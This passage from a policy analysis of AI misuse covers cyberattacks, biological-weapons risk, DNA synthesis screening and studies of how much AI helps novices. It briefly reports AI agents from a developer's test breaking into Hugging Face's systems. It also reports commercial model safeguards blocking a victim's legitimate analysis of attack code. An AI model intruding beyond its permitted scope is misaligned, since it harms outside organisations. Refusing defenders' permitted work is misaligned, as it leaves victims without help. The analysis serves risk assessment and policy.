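Suppose 100 groups are using AI to attack hospitals. Forty have their own accounts with a commercial developer, 30 buy resold access, and 30 run open models. Identity checks could affect at most the 40 groups with their own accounts. Monitoring could also affect the 30 with resold access, or 70 in all. If all 70 lost access and half of them switched to open models, 65 groups would still be attacking. Hospitals would still need to defend themselves against most of the original attackers, even though the developer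 had done everything asked of it.

A developer's duties still have value, particularly while the best commercial models are ahead of the open ones, because groups that switch to open models would have to work with weaker tools. That value falls as open models improve, so an assessor should check the gap between the two instead of assuming that it will last.

Safeguards on commercial models can also hinder victims of an attack. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack on its systems, it had to submit large amounts of real attack code, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. This let it reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than days, and kept the stolen passwords from leaving its systems. OpenAI later gave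 Hugging Face access to a programme for vetted defenders. That access would have been more useful before the attack, but it is hard to arrange in advance for every hospital and water company that might need it.

### How the expert ratings compare with the events

The MIT panel finished its ratings in November 2025, eight months before the Hugging Face break-in and about ten months before the autumn attacks began to rise. Those events are therefore a fair test of the ratings. The espionage campaign is a weaker test because Anthropic published its account on 13 November, and some panellists may have read it before they gave their final answers.

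| Panel's rating | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose developers are highly responsible | Supports it, since Anthropic could see and close the accounts | Supports it, since OpenAI built the models and ran the test |
| Developers are moderately vulnerable | Little evidence | Supports it, though OpenAI suffered an intrusion as well as legal trouble |
| Infrastructure providers are usually the least vulnerable | Little evidence | Contradicts it for a hosting platform, but fits the panel's exceptions |
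| Affected stakeholders have limited responsibility | Little evidence about the victims' defences | Contradicts it, since Hugging Face stopped the attack |
| Governance actors are highly responsible | Complicates it, since a state was the suspected attacker | Little evidence, since states acted only afterwards |

The third row needs careful reading because the break-in involved dangerous capabilities, one of the panel's exceptions to the typical rating of 2. The ratings for individual risks would have given an assessor some warning of the attack, which the typical rating alone would not.

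The clearest conflict is over the responsibility of victims. The panel's rating of 2 to 3 for affected stakeholders looks too low for Hugging Face, which had the skill to detect and remove hundreds of cooperating agents. The British agency's view that good security would have stopped nearly all the autumn attacks also suggests a higher rating. However, that view concerns victims' capability rather than their obligation. Hugging Face's ability to protect itself does not mean it should bear responsibility for a failure in someone else's test.

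Both events support the panel's view of developers' capability, but the developers' causal influence differed. Anthropic supplied a tool that other people chose to abuse, so it would need to monitor its customers better. The other attack came from OpenAI's own test, so OpenAI would need to control its experiments better. The autumn attacks are a third case, in which the developer of an open model contributed to the harm but could no longer stop it.

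The espionage targets partly match the panel's ranking of sectors, which put information and finance near the top. Chemical manufacturers fit less well. A spy may want a company's formulas even if the company uses little AI, so this kind of targeting reflects what the victim owns more than how vulnerable it is.

### Why two cases cannot settle relative vulnerability

The two intrusions became public because Anthropic could watch its own accounts, and because Hugging Face had strong monitoring and chose to publish what it found. An attack with an open-weight model on a small clinic that keeps no logs might never be recorded. Well-defended organisations can seem to suffer more attacks than badly defended ones because they notice and report more of them.

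The numbers are also too small to show which kinds of organisation were more vulnerable. If Anthropic's "handful" of successes means five out of 30, the success rate was about 17%. Even if the 30 targets were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 35%. They were not random, because the attackers picked organisations they wanted to spy on. Dividing 30 targets evenly among four kinds of organisation leaves seven or eight of each. One break-in among eight banks and two among eight technology companies would not show that technology companies were twice as vulnerable.

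Neither case provides much evidence about sensitivity, the damage a victim suffers once an attacker gets in. Anthropic did not report what the stolen data was worth, and the agents at Hugging Face were not trying to cause damage. If the same agents had entered a hospital's network and accidentally disrupted it, patients could have been hurt within hours.

Ranking the roles would require records of both failed and successful attacks, sorted by the victim's role and security, along with the resulting losses. Japan's breach reports are a start, but they count only successful attacks. If reports from hospitals doubled, the regulator could not tell whether hospitals had become easier to break into or attackers had tried twice as often.

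## Biological weapons and the actors outside the AI supply chain

Anthropic and Hugging Face caught the two intrusions because the attackers were using monitored computers. Making a biological weapon also takes materials, equipment and laboratory work, very little of which an AI developer can see. In its draft guidance on misuse, the U.S. AI Safety Institute accepted that controls on dangerous materials might matter more than the model. The people who apply those controls mostly work outside the AI industry, and most AI risk frameworks leave them out.

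### What the chemical and biological appendix covers

In an appendix applying the draft's advice to chemical and biological weapons, the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests that developers consider states separately from three kinds of non-state attacker: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with a doctorate or similar expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money.

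A developer then considers the barriers each attacker faces. Technical barriers are scientific, such as the skill needed to work out why an experiment failed. Operational barriers are practical, such as the cost of equipment or a supplier's checks on its customers. Motivational barriers include the fear of getting caught and the belief that a weapon would be too hard to make.

The institute expects models to help more readily with technical barriers than with operational ones, since a model can write laboratory instructions but cannot supply a laboratory. An attacker who overcomes only the technical barriers may still do limited harm. But a model could also weaken motivational barriers by making the work look manageable and reducing the need for collaborators, who might have second thoughts and call the police.

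The appendix sorts models' abilities into seven task categories and gives each a "use profile" that reflects the balance between its legitimate and harmful uses.

| Use profile | Categories of task | Suggested access |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed dual-use | Bringing scientific knowledge together | Basic identity checks and monitoring |
| High-impact dual-use | Laboratory assistance, laboratory automation, obtaining or making agents, designing agents and testing them on a computer | Also checks on the user's institution, with closer monitoring |
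| Predominantly harmful | Turning an agent into a weapon, getting around biosecurity controls | Highly restricted, with continuous monitoring |

Checking a user's institution should help against a lone actor who has none, but it may do little against a trained scientist with a real university post. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the conversations voluntarily. The cases suggest that developers should watch experts as well as novices, although they do not show that anyone involved wanted a weapon.

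### Who else can prevent or limit an attack

The institute recommends that AI developers work with four kinds of organisation outside their industry: DNA synthesis companies, biological resource centres (which store and distribute microbes and cells), cloud laboratories (which run automated experiments for remote customers) and contract research organisations. The draft's eight groups include none of them. The table lists other parties that could help.

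| Party | What it can prevent | What it can detect | How it can help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis companies | Sales of dangerous DNA | Suspicious orders and customers | Give investigators order records |
| Makers of benchtop DNA synthesisers | Unapproved jobs on their machines | Attempts to run such jobs | Update or replace unsafe machines |
| Biological resource centres | Supply to people without a valid purpose | False credentials | Trace who received a sample |
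| Cloud and contract laboratories | Dangerous experiments for customers | Unusual patterns of requests | Reconstruct what a customer did |
| Makers of specialised biological models | Access to the riskiest abilities | Abuse of models they run themselves | Help researchers design treatments |
| Border agents | Entry of suspect material | Undeclared samples | Preserve evidence |
| Public health agencies and hospitals | Very little before a release | Unusual illness | Treat patients and slow the spread |

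A DNA company that uses no AI has no clear place among the MIT survey's seven roles, except perhaps as an affected stakeholder, a role the panel rated low for responsibility. The DHS framework includes hospitals as operators but gives them no duties specific to an outbreak.

Makers of specialised biological models fit the MIT survey's category of specialised developers, but the EU and state rules for frontier models leave them out. The institute's appendix also leaves them out, and notes that testing a protein design model usually takes different methods. Interest in these models has grown because they can help design new proteins and organisms, according to *BioTIER* (2026). A general-purpose model can also guide a person through using a specialised one, so testing either model alone could miss what a person could do with both.

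Some of these parties cannot fully use their legal powers. US border agents, for example, can seize suspect biological material but lack standard protocols for identifying it (Atanda, 2026, *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*).

### How DNA synthesis screening works

DNA synthesis companies make physical DNA molecules from sequences of chemical letters that customers send them. Researchers use this service to study diseases and develop medicines. Some laboratories now have benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site.

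A company that screens its DNA orders compares each sequence with those of known dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for it. It needs both checks because a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

DNA synthesis companies are better placed than cloud providers to act as checkpoints because they have to read an order to fill it, whereas a cloud provider normally cannot see what its customers' work is for.

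In 2009 leading gene synthesis companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and voluntarily agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and tell the authorities about worrying orders (The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*). The US government had not yet published any guidance for the companies.

Screening software also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening tools had missed many AI-designed variants of proteins of concern. After updates, the tools caught an average of about 97% of the variants the researchers judged most likely to work. The roughly 3% that still got through are a reason to check customers as well as sequences.

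### US screening policy since 2024

The US government issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life sciences research. Funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines only from suppliers that followed a new framework. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework (ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

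The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late, and will take full effect in October 2027. This comparison draws on the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Whose purchases it covers | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Same |
| Evidence that a supplier screens | Mostly the supplier's own word | Certification, using screening software that NIST has verified |
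| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that verified software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use |
| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and those running the verified software report flagged orders directly |

Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by posing as an attacker. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding immediately, for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's institution, so universities have a strong reason to check what their staff buy.

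Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but said it was unclear whether NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. His comments appear in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *Science*. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

### Gaps in coverage

The new policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both federal and private customers may find it simplest to screen everyone, but nothing requires it to. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and without that expense it can charge less than competitors that screen. This is the same incentive problem as in the earlier moral hazard example, but here the company under pressure to skip a safeguard sells DNA instead of AI.

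The rules for benchtop synthesisers apply only to new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older ones are still in use. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back or offer a trade-in. Gronvall also noted that the policy applies only in the United States, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it from a synthesis company.

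Congress could close the gap for private buyers by passing a law, which would also be harder for a future president to undo. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would require screening. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and was with the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier, reseller and machine maker that sells to American or foreign customers, regardless of who funds the buyer.

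In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). AI companies can easily support this because another industry would have to do the screening. But leaders of American DNA companies signed too, which makes sense if they already screen and want their competitors to bear the same cost.

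*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand to develop their own screening rules. It suggests that American requirements could spread screening without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell in the United States. The requirements would not affect a supplier with no American customers.

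The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). An attacker would look for suppliers that don't screen, so those suppliers matter much more than their share suggests. The targets partly address this by also including enough secrecy that an attacker could not easily tell which suppliers were weak.

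### How much AI models help novices

The case for restricting general-purpose models depends heavily on whether they let untrained people do work that used to require an expert. Two large studies in 2026 had very different results on this question.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Those with AI were about four times as accurate (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, although the experts worked without AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

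The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with AI help, so the novices were not getting the full benefit of the models. A few participants also found some of the questions online. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected their effort.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, to work in a real laboratory with either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that represent the steps in producing a virus. The researchers used a type of virus not known to cause disease.

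Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on some measures, such as growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the group without AI. They also generally got further through the individual steps. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. If 10% of novices would succeed at a task without AI, about 14% would succeed with it, but the true figure could be anywhere from 7% to 26%.

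The study was less conclusive than its size suggests. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's appendix recommends examining the best performers, since one capable attacker may be enough, but nine successes are too few to learn much from. Still, the study was far larger than earlier laboratory trials, which had only eight or ten participants, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

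### The dispute over the laboratory result

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is tacit knowledge, the practical skill people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text only describes. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots may not help novices much more.

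Researchers at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND read the trial's transcripts and found another cause, which was that the models frequently gave wrong advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). The researchers also checked advice from newer models and found it was better, so a trial with 2026 models might find a larger effect. But novices need more than correct advice, and the reanalysis did not test whether people could carry it out.

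*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), also from SecureBio, argues that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial gives this argument some support, since more than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be much harder for beginners. But the very low completion rate for the core tasks is evidence against it. SecureBio researchers also worked on the computer-based study, so these sources are not fully independent.

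The laboratory trial did not test some operational barriers, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials. The results therefore cannot show how many would have got that far alone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. This makes sense if they expected other barriers to stop many of the extra people who gained laboratory skills.

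Developers often have to decide whether to release a model on weaker evidence than this. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a small trial comparing how much the company's new model and an existing one helped novices write a plan. This comparison is a sensible way to look for marginal risk, but the result was not statistically significant and the trial involved no laboratory work. It also tested only novices, whereas the users in Anthropic's five cases were scientists.

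### Exposure and the capacity to respond

Some organisations are more exposed to cyberattacks than others. A water utility that takes its controllers off the public internet, for example, is harder to reach than one that leaves them online. In a pandemic, nearly everyone who meets other people is exposed, including the staff of AI companies, cloud providers and regulators, so ranking the MIT survey's seven roles by exposure would be of little use. Sensitivity varies, but it depends more on age, health and access to medical care than on a person's position in the AI supply chain.

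This applies to diseases that spread between people, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute's appendix treats separately from chemicals and from biological agents that do not spread. An attacker might release those at a transport hub or a public event, where exposure depends on who is there, so exposure is still useful for deciding what to protect.

The ability to notice and respond makes a bigger difference when a disease spreads. Suppose the residents of two cities are equally exposed to a new disease at the start, with ten cases in each city, and cases double every four days. A city that detects the outbreak after 12 days has 80 cases, while one that takes 28 days has 1,280. An assessor comparing the cities would learn more from how quickly their laboratories can identify an unfamiliar illness than from how much AI their hospitals use.

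*Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), is organised around this kind of capacity, with chapters on prevention, detection, attribution (working out who was responsible), readiness and response, and resilience. AI models and DNA screening both come under prevention. Unlike a list of roles in the AI supply chain, this arrangement gives a public health laboratory or a vaccine maker a clear place.

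The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US biosecurity system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threat. Gronvall supports DNA screening and also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Both would help in a natural pandemic, so the money would be useful even if AI turned out to give attackers little help. But they cannot protect the first people infected, and a vaccine may take months to reach everyone else.
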